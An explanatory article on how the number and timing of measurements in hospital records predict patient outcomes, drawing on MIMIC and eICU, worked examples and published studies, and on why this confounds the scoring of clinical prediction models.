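# How the frequency and timing of hospital measurements predict patient outcomes, and why this confounds the evaluation of clinical models

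## Hospital charts, prediction models and how they are scored

Clinical prediction models estimate the chance that a patient has a condition or will have a particular outcome, such as sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) or death in hospital. Many are trained on electronic health records, which staff fill in as they care for patients. When staff are worried about a patient, they take measurements more often and order tests at night that could otherwise wait until morning. The number and timing of measurements can therefore predict outcomes even without the results, which makes it hard to tell what a high-scoring model has learned about the patient's body.

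Two patients on the same ward both have a blood pressure of 110/70 and a creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) of 1.1 mg/dL at noon. Over the past 24 hours, nurses have charted the first patient's vital signs every four hours and the second's every fifteen minutes. Most people would worry more about the second patient, even though the latest values are the same. The first chart has about 6 sets of vital signs from that period and the second about 96, so a computer could rank the patients the same way just by counting them. That ranking could be wrong, because the second patient may have had an operation after which the ward monitors everyone closely.

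### What a hospital record holds

An electronic health record is mostly a long list of timestamped entries. Nurses enter vital signs, such as heart rate, blood pressure and temperature, and log the drug doses they give. Doctors order laboratory tests and drugs, the laboratory sends back results, and all of them write notes. They do this mainly to care for patients and bill for that care, and far less for research. As Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) point out in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, routine data are often sporadic and noisy for that reason, and they reflect the processes that produced them.

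An entry thus records both a fact about the patient and a decision by staff. A potassium result, for example, gives the level in the patient's blood and shows that a clinician thought it worth checking at that hour. In MIMIC, a public database of records from a Boston hospital, the documentation for the *labevents* table lists columns for the result and its normal range, as well as for who ordered the test and whether the order was routine or urgent. A drug entry may record only the decision. The medication table of eICU, a second public database, holds orders, and Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018) warn in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* that there is no guarantee the patient received the drug.

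Sometimes a protocol sets the interval between measurements, leaving staff little to decide. In Britain, the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017) bases the interval on the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. A patient who scores 0 needs a check at least every 12 hours, one who scores 1 to 4 at least every 4 to 6 hours, and one who scores 5 or more at least every hour. At 7 or more, the college's *Additional guidance* calls continuous monitoring essential. Treatment can also determine how often staff take measurements. Johnson and colleagues show the chart of a patient admitted to intensive care after a cardiac arrest. Staff took far more temperature readings at the start of the stay than later because they were controlling the patient's temperature as a treatment.

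Some chart entries are recorded automatically. In eICU, bedside monitors sample vital signs every minute, and the system archives the median of every five minutes without a human check. Staff judgement has little effect on which patients have heart rate data, since 96% of them do. It has much more effect on which patients have readings of pressure inside the skull, because staff must first decide to place a probe. Pollard and colleagues count these readings in only 0.81% of patients, but those patients have an average of 1,610 each, covering about 134 hours.

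Most MIMIC measurements have two time stamps, the "charttime" and the "storetime". MIMIC's *The chartevents table* describes the charttime of a bedside reading as the closest proxy for when someone took the measurement. The storetime is when staff entered or validated it. A nurse may validate a 04:00 heart rate at 04:40, but MIMIC also gives an example of the reverse, a 04:00 coma score that staff validated at 03:50. The gap matters more for blood tests, because the charttime is usually when the blood was drawn and the storetime is when staff could first see the result, often much later.

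### From a record to a model's inputs

To train a model, researchers first fix a prediction time, such as 24 hours after admission to intensive care. The observation window is the part of the record before that time that the model can use. The outcome label is what the model has to predict, such as whether the patient died before leaving hospital. The choice of time stamp affects which data fall inside the window. If a nurse draws blood at hour 23 and the laboratory reports the result at hour 25, sorting the data by charttime, the time of the draw, puts a result in the window that no doctor had at hour 24.

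Most models need a number for every input, but no patient has had every test. Researchers fill the gaps by imputation, which means putting in a plausible value, such as the average across patients or the patient's own last result. Many also add a missing-value flag, an extra input that is 1 if the test is absent and 0 if it is present. For an input with categories, "missing" can be one more category.

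The following invented record covers six hours, with the prediction due at 06:00.

| Charted at | Item | Value | Time since previous entry for the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | Systolic blood pressure | 118 mmHg | first entry |
| 04:00 | Systolic blood pressure | 112 mmHg | 4 hours |
| 05:00 | Systolic blood pressure | 109 mmHg | 1 hour |
| 05:15 | Creatinine | 1.1 mg/dL | first entry |
| 05:30 | Systolic blood pressure | 110 mmHg | 30 minutes |
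| 05:45 | Systolic blood pressure | 110 mmHg | 15 minutes |
| no entry | Lactate | no test | no test |

From the value column, a values-only model would get a latest blood pressure of 110, a lowest of 109, a creatinine of 1.1, and an imputed figure for lactate (a blood marker that can rise when tissues run short of oxygen). A pattern-only model would get the measurement pattern, meaning how often, when and with what gaps staff recorded things. Here that includes counts of five blood pressures and one creatinine, a flag for the absent lactate, and gaps that shrink from four hours to fifteen minutes. These inputs are extraneous features, because none of them directly describes the patient's body. The patient looks fairly steady from the values alone, but the shrinking gaps suggest that something happened at about five o'clock.

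A values-only model has no explicit inputs for count or timing, but it can still get some information about them from the values, so the split in the table is only approximate. The lowest of 96 blood pressures will tend to be lower than the lowest of 6 even if the two patients are equally ill, so a "lowest value" input partly reflects the number of measurements. And if every untested patient gets the same imputed lactate, such as exactly 1.5, that value works almost as well as a flag for a missing test.

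### Informative presence and informative observation

*Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (Sisk, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reviews 36 articles on methods for using informative presence and informative observation in prediction. Informative presence means that whether a patient has data at a given time carries information about their health. Informative observation means that the timing, frequency or intensity of measurement carries information about how the patient's health is changing. Even after accounting for everything recorded so far, whether staff take a measurement now is still associated with the patient's current condition.

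In their example of informative presence, one person has a single blood pressure reading on file, taken when their pressure was at its highest. Another has none, because their pressure was always normal and nobody saw a need to measure it. Their example of informative observation uses two real intensive-care patients from MIMIC. One has many more blood glucose readings than the other, probably because that patient's glucose was much higher and more variable. Neither case is quite missing data in the ordinary sense, because nobody had meant to collect the absent values.

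The commonest way to use the information, in 24 of the 36 articles, is to give the model flags or summary measures as extra inputs. With a count, the model in the review has this form:

g(P) = β₀ + β₁X + β₂Z + γQ

P is the probability of the outcome and g is a link function, typically the log-odds. In the reviewers' running example, X is the patient's bilirubin (a blood marker of liver function), Z is a blood pressure that every patient has, and Q is the number of times staff measured bilirubin in the first 24 hours. If the coefficient γ is not zero, two patients with the same bilirubin and blood pressure get different predicted risks because staff tested one of them more. Removing γQ gives a values-only model, and removing β₁X and β₂Z instead gives a pattern-only model.

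Sisk and colleagues think γ is usually a good thing to have in a model. Researchers estimating the effect of a drug have long treated uneven measurement as a nuisance, but someone who only wants good predictions can use it as extra information. Sisk and colleagues cite *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018), which found that the timing of a laboratory test can predict survival better than its result. They concede that the link between testing and outcome is unlikely to be causal, and it may not hold in a unit with other habits. It may not hold even in the same unit once a new model is introduced, because a model that uses bilirubin gives staff a reason to measure it in everyone. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) makes the same point with synthetic data. Once staff know that a variable is predictive, they may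 record it differently, and a missing value then no longer means what it did in the training data.

### The public intensive-care databases

Much of the research on these questions uses a few public databases from intensive care, where records are densest. MIMIC-III covers one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, from 2001 to 2012. In *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) report 38,597 adult patients, many of them admitted more than once, and deaths in 11.5% of adult hospital admissions. An average admission has 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements, which gives models many patterns to learn from. To protect privacy, the researchers moved each patient's dates into the future by a random amount, but they kept the intervals between entries, the time of day and the day of the week, so a test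 done at 3 a.m. on a Sunday is still recorded at that hour and on that day.

*MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) continues the series at the same hospital as MIMIC-III. This release covers 2008 to 2022 and has 94,458 intensive-care stays among 546,028 hospitalisations. The two databases overlap from 2008 to 2012 and their patient identifiers do not match, so a study that trains on one and tests on the other may have the same patients in both its training and test data. The MIMIC team has published a subset of MIMIC-III that excludes the shared patients, but both databases still reflect the practices of a single hospital.

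eICU is the usual counterweight. It has 200,859 unit stays from 2014 and 2015, at 208 hospitals across the United States that used a remote-monitoring service from the company Philips, and the MIMIC hospital was not among them. More hospitals means more ways of charting. Only 152 of the 208 have any entries in the table for drug infusions, and 89% have none in the table for bacterial cultures, which staff had to fill in by hand. Units also differed in the software links that fed the database, and where a link was lacking, Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *eICU Collaborative Research Database*, caution, there are no data even if staff made the measurements. An absent test in Boston may well mean that nobody was worried. In eICU it may mean that nobody had connected the laboratory's computer.

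### How researchers score a model

Six imaginary patients can illustrate three common measures. A model estimates their risks of death as 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The second and third patients die, and the others live.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Pairing each of the two patients who died with each of the four who lived gives eight pairs. Both patients who died scored higher than three of the survivors but lower than the one at 0.7, so the model ranks six of the eight pairs correctly and has an AUROC of 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

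The AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) depends on how many survivors the model flags along with the patients who die. Starting from the top of the list, the model must flag two patients to catch the first death, which gives a precision (the share of flagged patients who die) of 1/2. It must flag three to catch both deaths, which gives a precision of 2/3. The average of the two, 0.58, is a standard approximation to the AUPRC. The chance level is the share of patients who have the outcome, which is two in six (0.33) here and would be about 0.115 for hospital death in MIMIC-III. An AUPRC of 0.4 would therefore be poor for these six patients but respectable for MIMIC-III.

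Log loss depends on the probabilities themselves. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each patient's actual outcome, averaged over all patients, so lower is better. The log loss for the six patients is 0.47, compared with 0.64 if everyone were given the same risk of one in three. Dividing all six risks by ten doesn't change the ranking, so AUROC and AUPRC stay the same, but the model now gives a 6% risk to someone who dies, and the log loss rises to 0.99.

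Many machine-learning researchers prefer AUPRC to AUROC when the outcome is rare, because they think AUROC makes the model look better than it is. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that AUPRC is not generally the better choice in such cases, and that it can favour improvements for groups in which the outcome is more common. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) also defends AUROC, but adds that no AUROC is high enough by itself to make a model useful, because usefulness depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed cases, which AUROC leaves out.

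All three measures compare predictions with outcomes, and none depends on which inputs the predictions came from. A good score therefore doesn't show how much a model relies on clinical values rather than on the pattern of measurement. Suppose a model with both inputs reaches an AUROC of 0.85 for death in hospital, and a pattern-only model still beats chance, with 0.75 on the same patients. The difference of 0.10 doesn't measure how much the patients' physiology contributes, because the two kinds of input overlap, and a values-only model might reach 0.83.

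## How the number and timing of measurements come to predict outcomes

Patients whom staff measure frequently die at a higher rate than patients whom staff measure rarely, because severe illness leads to both more measurements and more deaths. In a causal graph, where an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second, one arrow runs from severity to the number of measurements and another from severity to death. No arrow runs from the measurements to death. Taking a patient's blood pressure every fifteen minutes does no harm, and if it has any effect it probably helps, because staff may notice a drop in pressure sooner. The number of measurements still predicts death because patients with more measurements are more likely to be severely ill.

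Sicker patients can have far more measurements than healthier ones. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) compared 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia, using their class on the American Society of Anesthesiologists' scale of general health. Patients in class 4, whose disease is a constant threat to life, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1.

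Severity affects the number of measurements mostly through the decisions of staff. A nurse who sees that a patient looks grey and confused takes another set of vital signs. But the number also depends on other things. A protocol may fix the interval, and a nurse with two patients can chart more than a nurse with eight. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) represents decisions about what to record and when separately in its causal graph. Those decisions can depend on the disease and on earlier results, but also on the hospital, the clinical team or whether the patient came in by ambulance. Hospitals also send their sickest patients to the units that measure everyone most often, so a unit's routine can predict death even if nobody there has made any judgement about the individual patient.

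As the eICU figures suggested, staff judgement has the least effect on whether routine measurements are taken and the most effect on whether specialised ones are. All 707 patients in *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) had a recorded blood pressure, but more than 99% had no result for homocysteine, which needs a specialised test.

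Researchers often call the measurement pattern a confounder. *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories* (2026) does so after finding that, among 297,861 participants in an American research programme, 32.1% of those who developed functional impairment lacked an albumin result, compared with 51.4% of the others. Strictly speaking, the confounder is severity, which affects both the measurement pattern and the outcome, and the pattern is a proxy for severity. The looser usage still makes sense, because people who use it usually mean that a model's score may come from the proxy rather than from what they intended.

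### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has 200 sick patients, 30% of whom die, and 800 stable patients, 2.5% of whom die. Nurses frequently chart 70% of the sick patients and 20% of the stable ones. How often they chart has no effect on who dies.

| | Sick | Stable | All patients | Deaths | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent charting | 140 | 160 | 300 | 42 + 4 = 46 | 15.3% |
| Ordinary charting | 60 | 640 | 700 | 18 + 16 = 34 | 4.9% |
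| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 60 + 20 = 80 | 8.0% |

A pattern-only model whose only input is a flag for frequent charting predicts a risk of 15.3% for patients with the flag and 4.9% for patients without it. Its AUROC is calculated by pairing each of the 80 patients who died with each of the 920 who lived, which makes 73,600 pairs. In 30,636 of them (46 × 666), only the patient who died has the flag, so the model ranks the pair correctly. In another 34,328, the flag is the same for both patients, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (30,636 + 17,164) / 73,600, or 0.65. A model given perfect information about who was sick would reach 0.80, so this one flag achieves half of that model's improvement over chance (0.50).

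The flag predicts death only through its link with severity. Among the sick patients, 42 of the 140 whom nurses charted frequently died, as did 18 of the other 60, so the death rate was 30% in both groups. Among the stable patients, the death rate was also the same with or without frequent charting.

Suppose the hospital then adopts a fixed protocol, and nurses chart everyone frequently. The patients are just as ill as before and 80 of them still die, but every patient now has the flag. The model gives them all a risk of 15.3%, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.50. The predictions are also nearly twice the true average of 8%.

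The first hospital's rule can perform worse than chance elsewhere. In another hospital, doctors recognise early which patients are dying and move them to comfort care, where nurses stop most routine checks. Nurses there chart only 20% of the sick patients frequently, but 70% of the stable ones, many of whom are recovering from operations. Of the 600 patients with the flag, 26 die (4.3%), and of the 400 without it, 54 die (13.5%). The rule still treats the flag as a sign of higher risk, so its AUROC is 0.35. If the second hospital trained its own model, the AUROC would return to 0.65, because the flag is as informative as before but now indicates lower risk.

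The AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.50 to 0.35 across the three cases, even though the patients' physical condition was the same in each. A real model's AUROC would usually fall less, because its many inputs include the measured values.

### Missing-data classes, and why imputation may not remove the signal

Statisticians usually treat this as a missing-data problem. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when researchers can safely ignore the process that made their data missing, and the standard division of missing data into three classes comes from that work. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains the classes with the example of a weighing scale. If the battery sometimes runs out, the lost weights are missing completely at random. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces and the researcher knows the surface each time, the weights are missing at random. If it fails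 more often for heavy objects, the weights are missing not at random.

Missing lactate results can fall into any of these classes. If a laboratory drops one tube in twenty, the lost values are missing completely at random. If a protocol calls for lactate whenever the recorded systolic pressure is below 90, the absent values are called "missing at random", even though they follow a strict rule. If a doctor orders lactate because the patient's hands are cold and mottled, and nobody writes that down, the absent values are missing not at random.

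The dropped tubes are the only case in which a pattern-only model would have nothing to use. Under the protocol, a lactate order adds nothing to a model that already has the blood pressure, but it is still informative to a pattern-only model, which doesn't have the blood pressure. In the case of the cold hands, the order would add information even to a model with every value on the chart. Researchers can't tell from the data which class they are in. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) points out that Rubin's "missing at random" condition is untestable.

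Delord (2026), in *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability*, used 11,362 intensive-care stays, about half of which had a lactate result from the first 24 hours. Of the patients with a result, 18.4% died in hospital, compared with 10.3% of those without. Delord trained a model on the tested patients, using nine routine inputs such as age, heart rate and creatinine but not lactate, and applied it to the untested ones. It predicted that 12.3% of them would die, so the routine inputs account for about 6 of the 8 percentage points between the two groups. The remaining 2 points (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 3.17) are a difference in risk between tested and untested patients with similar values for those inputs. Ventilation and arterial blood sampling, which were not among the model's inputs, also predicted who got a lactate test.

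Delord also tried to correct the error by filling in the missing lactate values, using the relation between lactate and the routine inputs in tested patients. The new model still overestimated the risk of untested patients by 2.00 points, almost exactly as much as before, because the imputed values were those a patient would have had if a doctor had been worried enough to order the test. Delord proves that the two models' errors must match when researchers impute in this way. In simulations, both errors disappeared when test orders depended only on the model's own inputs, however strongly, and were about five points when the orders depended on other signs of the disease.

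Even after imputation, a model can detect which values were measured. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, proved that after almost any smooth imputation, a sufficiently flexible model with enough data can predict as well as if it had been given the observed values and the missing-value flags. This holds for all three missing-data classes. For example, if a researcher fills in missing lactate values with a formula based on age and blood pressure, then in a three-dimensional plot of age, blood pressure and lactate, the patients with imputed lactate lie exactly on the formula's surface. Patients with measured lactate scatter above and below it, so a flexible model can separate the two groups. However, the theorem assumes unlimited data, and the function the model has to learn may have sudden jumps, so a simple model or one trained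 on little data may miss much of the signal.

*Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of prediction, using the example of a model that predicts severe brain injury from whether the patient takes blood thinners. Patients with a brain injury often can't say what they take, so a missing answer itself suggests a brain injury. One kind of prediction uses only the answer, if there is one. The other also uses whether the patient answered, and it can't do worse on average as long as the reasons for missing answers stay the same.

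The prediction that ignores the pattern is also harder to estimate. The training data include every patient's observed values and pattern, so researchers can estimate the pattern-based prediction directly, whatever the missing-data class. To leave the pattern out, they need assumptions about the unmeasured values. Multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with random draws from a plausible range, can do this if the data are missing at random and the models are right. When Catoire and colleagues simulated data that were missing not at random, multiple imputation succeeded in one of three scenarios. Deleting the flags and imputing the gaps therefore does not guarantee a model free of the measurement signal.

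### Four routes into the model

So far, "severity" has stood for everything that links the chart to the outcome. There are at least four such links, and they matter in different ways.

One reason measurements predict outcomes is that they reflect staff judgement. For example, a nurse may think a patient looks worse at 3 a.m. and call a doctor, who orders a lactate test. A model making a prediction at 6 a.m. can use that order. The order may also reflect information recorded nowhere else, such as how the patient was breathing or his wife's remark that he wasn't himself. An order for troponin, a marker of heart damage, similarly shows that a doctor was considering a heart attack. In both cases, though, someone on the staff already suspected the problem. In the worked example, the model ranks patients exactly as the nurses did when they decided whom to chart frequently.

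Another is label leakage, in which a model's inputs contain information about the outcome in a form that would be unavailable or useless when the prediction is needed. Billing codes, for example, would be unavailable because hospitals finalise them only after discharge, yet researchers often use them to predict what happened during the same stay. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained three models on only these codes, from 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV. The models predicted death in hospital with AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976, and the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the strongest predictors. The researchers also reviewed 92 studies that had used MIMIC data to predict an outcome of the same admission, and found that 37 used such codes as inputs.

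Some of that AUROC may not be leakage, since doctors know about a patient's diabetes or broken leg from the start. But a diagnosis, like a measurement, may also be predictive because a clinician chose to record it. In one of the three models, a superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important input. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians who document a scratched eye probably have nothing more serious to treat.

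Information can also arrive before the outcome but too late to be useful. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that the usual advice against leakage, to use only what was in the record before the prediction time, is not enough. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and starts antibiotics at noon, and the patient meets the formal criteria at two o'clock. A model that uses the antibiotic order to predict sepsis at one o'clock follows this advice, but its prediction comes after clinical recognition, the moment when staff first acted on their suspicion. Notes about comfort care have the same problem. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) describes them as the consequence of a decision already made, so a model that uses them to predict death is relying on that decision.

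Whether an input counts as leakage therefore depends on the task. The same antibiotic order would be a good input for predicting which sepsis patients will still be in hospital a week later. This is also why it is hard to separate leakage from staff judgement using the data alone. A lactate order twelve hours before treatment may be an early hint, while one five minutes before the antibiotics is probably part of the same decision.

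Leakage can also come from how researchers cut up the record. Lasko and colleagues describe studies in which the records of sepsis patients run from admission to the onset of sepsis, while those of other patients run until discharge. Time since admission then gives the answer away, as does coming off a ventilator, which usually happens near the end of a stay. A plain count of measurements would do the same, because a longer stretch of record contains more of them. (Longer stays also cause trouble when researchers judge a model by its highest score over the whole stay, since they give it more chances to produce a high one.)

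Local habit is a third reason that measurements predict outcomes. A blood sample taken at 3 a.m. suggests that someone was worried if the ward draws its routine samples at 6 a.m., but not if it draws them at 3 a.m. Lasko and colleagues note that a powerful model can learn what it means that a test took place at a weekend or that a particular physician ordered it, and can even infer which hospital a record came from. Some of these habits predict outcomes only because different units and hospitals treat different patients, as with the unit that charts every patient every hour.

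Finally, the number and timing of measurements can predict an outcome because they help determine which patients are labeled as having it. One standard criterion for acute kidney injury is a rise in creatinine of at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, and detecting a rise requires at least two blood tests. Sepsis-3, the definition of sepsis in general use since 2016, requires both an infection and organ dysfunction. Researchers who apply it to hospital records usually infer a suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose doctors never suspected an infection can't count as a sepsis case, however ill they are. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* calls this "hidden missingness", because the record rarely distinguishes a patient without the disease from one in whom nobody looked for it.

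This route adds an arrow to the causal graph, from measurement to the label. Suppose 1,000 patients have daily creatinine tests and another 1,000 have only occasional ones, and 100 patients in each group have a kidney injury. Daily testing detects 90 of the injuries in the first group, and occasional testing detects 30 in the second. Recorded kidney injury is then three times as common among patients with daily tests, and a model whose only input is whether a patient had daily tests gets an AUROC of 0.63. That is nearly as good as the charting flag in the first example, although testing frequency here is unrelated to the actual state of patients' kidneys.

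Collecting data on more patients won't fix this, and neither will filling in the missing labels with a second model unless the reasons for testing are well understood. *Prediction-based Inference in Electronic Health Record (EHR)-linked Biobanks with Clinically Informative Outcomes* (2026) notes that existing methods for predicting unobserved laboratory outcomes rely on assumptions about why the outcomes are missing, and that in health records, whether an outcome is missing may depend on its value.

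A related mistake is to give the model the values that define the label. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) found that many studies did this with kidney function tests. Their models may be useful for sorting existing patients, but a high score is not evidence that they can predict the disease early. *Label leakage unmasked* (2026) reports the same problem in autism screening models whose inputs include the questionnaire answers used to generate the label.

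### When the signal is a confound

Whether any of these routes is a problem depends on what the model is for. A hospital may only want to rank its own patients, for example to decide who should get the last intensive-care bed. It may want to use the model to give staff new information, as an early-warning alarm should. Or researchers may want to learn about physiology, such as which changes in the body come before sepsis, and expect their findings to hold in other hospitals.

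| Route | Ranking patients locally | Telling staff something new | Learning physiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff judgement | Useful while practice stays the same | Confound, unless the user didn't know of it | Confound |
| Label leakage | Confound | Confound | Confound |
| Local habit | Useful while practice stays the same | Rarely useful | Confound |
| Labels that need a test | Confound if the disease is the target | Confound, and untested patients are overlooked | Confound |

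Many people would object to calling so much of this a confound, because they consider any input available at prediction time legitimate. An order for a lactate test is as much a fact about the patient's stay as a potassium result, they would argue, and a model that discards it will be needlessly less accurate. Lasko and colleagues defend the use of such information, even though they worry a great deal about models that fail in new hospitals. A radiologist who looks at a scan also wants to know who ordered it and why, and a pathologist asks what led to the biopsy. They see no reason why a computer shouldn't use this kind of information too, if it can. Sisk and colleagues take the same view.

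For ranking patients locally, this seems right. If nurses' worries help to identify who will deteriorate, a hospital with one free bed should use them, whether or not the model has learned anything about shock. Even here, information counts as "available" only if it comes in a form that can still affect the decision, which excludes label leakage. Labels that depend on a test are also a problem, because a model may have an excellent AUROC while ranking patients by who will be diagnosed rather than by who has the disease.

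The argument is much weaker for an alarm. A doctor who has just ordered blood cultures learns nothing from an alert that went off because she ordered them. An alarm should be compared with what the staff already think, or tested among patients about whom they are equally worried. An AUROC compares it with chance, which doesn't show whether it tells the staff anything new. The charting flag from the worked example fails the test among equally worrying patients completely, because it can't rank the 300 frequently charted patients against one another.

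Even when some staff already know that a patient is at risk, others may not. A night nurse may be worried about a patient without the consultant, who is responsible for six wards, knowing about it. A model that collects such worries and passes them on could be valuable. But it would then be a communication tool, and should be compared with cheaper ones, such as a button that nurses can press when they are concerned.

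Even if measurement patterns are available to a model, that does not justify using them to learn physiology, because they can easily be misread. Lasko and colleagues describe a similar problem with a well-known 1997 model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. A later analysis found that patients with asthma were more likely to survive than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. The prediction was correct for patients who get the usual care. But anyone who read it as a fact about physiology would conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia, and might send patients with asthma home.

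Removing every input that staff behaviour affects is impractical because it affects nearly all of them. In the journal version of *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, Lasko and colleagues propose dividing the work between two models. Each hospital would train its own "process model" to estimate the patient's underlying condition from the local record, and all hospitals would share a "disease model" that makes predictions from that condition. The best evidence for the idea comes from eye scans. A system for referring patients with retinal disease had an error rate of 5.5% on its original scanner and 46% on a new one. Retraining only the part that turned the raw image into a map of tissue layers reduced the error rate to 3%. Experts can see tissue layers and label them by hand, but nobody can do that for "severity", so it is unclear how well the approach would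 work on hospital charts.

### The curse of knowing

Even for ranking patients locally, the measurement pattern is useful only while staff go on measuring as they did before. Groenwold calls this "the curse of knowing" and explains it with cholesterol tests in general practice. A doctor who thinks a patient's heart is fine may never order one. A missing result can then be a better sign than a low cholesterol, because a doctor who ordered the test saw some reason to check. A model trained on such records will give untested patients the lowest risk. If the doctor learns that the model uses cholesterol and changes whom she tests, that prediction may be wrong.

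In Groenwold's simulation, a model's performance depends on how staff decide whom to measure. The simulation has 20,000 patients and one predictor, which is missing for about half of them, mostly those at lower risk. A model with a missing-value flag gets an AUROC of 0.699 on new patients if the reasons for measuring stay the same. This is higher than the 0.663 of a model trained and tested with everyone's value, because the flag also reflects a risk factor that the records don't contain. The flagged model's AUROC falls to 0.541 if staff instead measure a random half of the patients, and to 0.500 if they measure no one. If they measure everyone, it is 0.663, but the predicted risks are about ten percentage points too high on average.

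In the same simulation, imputing the missing values from a statistical model without a flag looks safer, with results of 0.622 when the reasons for measuring stay the same and 0.663 when a random half of the values are missing. But the second figure is unrealistically high. It equals the result with no missing values, almost certainly because the imputation used the patients' outcomes, which no hospital has at prediction time. The simulation is also a single invented scenario, as Groenwold stresses, so it can't be used to estimate how large the effect would be in a real clinic.

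Hiding a model's inputs from staff might help. Groenwold expects doctors to change their measuring habits more if they fill in a score chart, which shows them what counts, than if software flags high-risk patients in the background. But hiding the inputs helps only partly, because staff also react to the predictions themselves. Sisk and colleagues describe a loop in which a model gives a patient a high score, nurses check that patient more often, and the extra checks raise the next score. In the worked example, a stable patient who got one false alarm could move from the 4.9% group to the 15.3% group without any change in their condition.

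Catoire and colleagues treat whether to use the measurement pattern as a trade-off that developers should settle before building a model. Using the pattern makes the model more accurate as long as measurement habits stay the same, but a measurement shift (a change in measuring or charting practice after training) can cancel the gain or turn it into a loss. Such a shift would not harm a prediction that properly leaves the pattern out. However, their results show that developers often cannot get such a prediction from hospital records without making assumptions that nobody can check.

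## Observational studies linking measurement patterns to survival

The same kind of signal seen in Groenwold's simulated patients also appears in real records. Agniel and colleagues studied 669,452 people, nearly everyone who had an appointment, emergency visit or stay at two large Boston hospitals in the year to July 2006. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they compared how well the test's result and its timing predicted whether a patient was still alive three years after that year ended. At that point, 95.0% of the patients were alive.

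### A white cell count at 4 a.m.

Agniel and colleagues' main example is the white blood cell count, which can be high during an infection and low after some cancer treatments. About a third of the patients had the test during the year, and 92.9% of them survived. The study compared patients by whether the test was ordered, without using its result. The tested patients were older than average, but even after adjusting for age, sex and race, their odds of death were 1.45 times those of patients without the test.

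To study timing, the researchers picked one of each patient's white cell counts at random, so that patients with many tests didn't have more weight than patients with few. They recorded the hour and weekday of the test order and, if the patient had an earlier count on file, the number of hours between the two. The table compares patients who had normal results at unusual times with patients who had abnormal results at ordinary times.

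| Normal result | Survived | Abnormal result | Survived (low count) | Survived (high count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 4 a.m. | 85.4% | At 4 p.m. | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| On a Sunday | 87.8% | On a Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last test | 78.9% | At least a year after the last test | 97.4% | 95.3% |

Overall, patients with a normal white cell count were more likely to survive (94.3%) than those with a low count (86.7%) or a high one (87.9%). But doctors rarely order the test in the middle of the night, or twice in a day, unless they think the patient is ill.

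The difference in survival between patients tested at 4 a.m. and at 4 p.m. partly reflects where they were. Early-morning samples come much more often from people staying in hospital, while many afternoon samples come from people who visit a clinic and go home. Agniel and colleagues found that the setting explained some of the link between hour and survival, but not all of it. A model for inpatients would probably gain less from the hour than the table suggests, because all its patients are in hospital.

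### Timing against results for 272 tests

Having a test had a statistically significant association with survival for 233 of the 272 tests, after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 211 of these, patients who had the test had higher odds of death, and blood gases (measures of oxygen, carbon dioxide and acidity) were among the strongest examples. Patients had lower odds of death if they had any of the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and the PSA test for prostate cancer, both typically ordered at routine check-ups at the two hospitals. An order can therefore be a good or bad sign, depending on why doctors usually place it, and a count of all a patient's tests mixes the two. These associations were common, but the figure of 233 doesn't show that they were strong, because even a weak association can be statistically significant with so many patients.

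For timing, the researchers used generalised additive models, a kind of logistic regression in which an input's effect can follow a curve. For patients with two tests of the same type, the timing model had roughly this form:

log-odds of survival = (age, sex and race) + f(hour) + g(weekday) + h(interval)

The data determine the shapes of f, g and h. The hour needs a curve because risk doesn't rise steadily from one midnight to the next. The competing model replaced the three timing terms with the test's result and the laboratory's "high" or "low" flag. It also needed curves, because very low and very high white cell counts are both bad signs. Each model also included the corresponding details of the earlier test.

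Agniel and colleagues built these two-test models for 210 types of test. For 36 of them, neither timing nor results improved on age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the remaining 174 tests (68%), including creatinine, potassium and the white cell count. The result predicted survival better for the other 56, including lactate, troponin and albumin.

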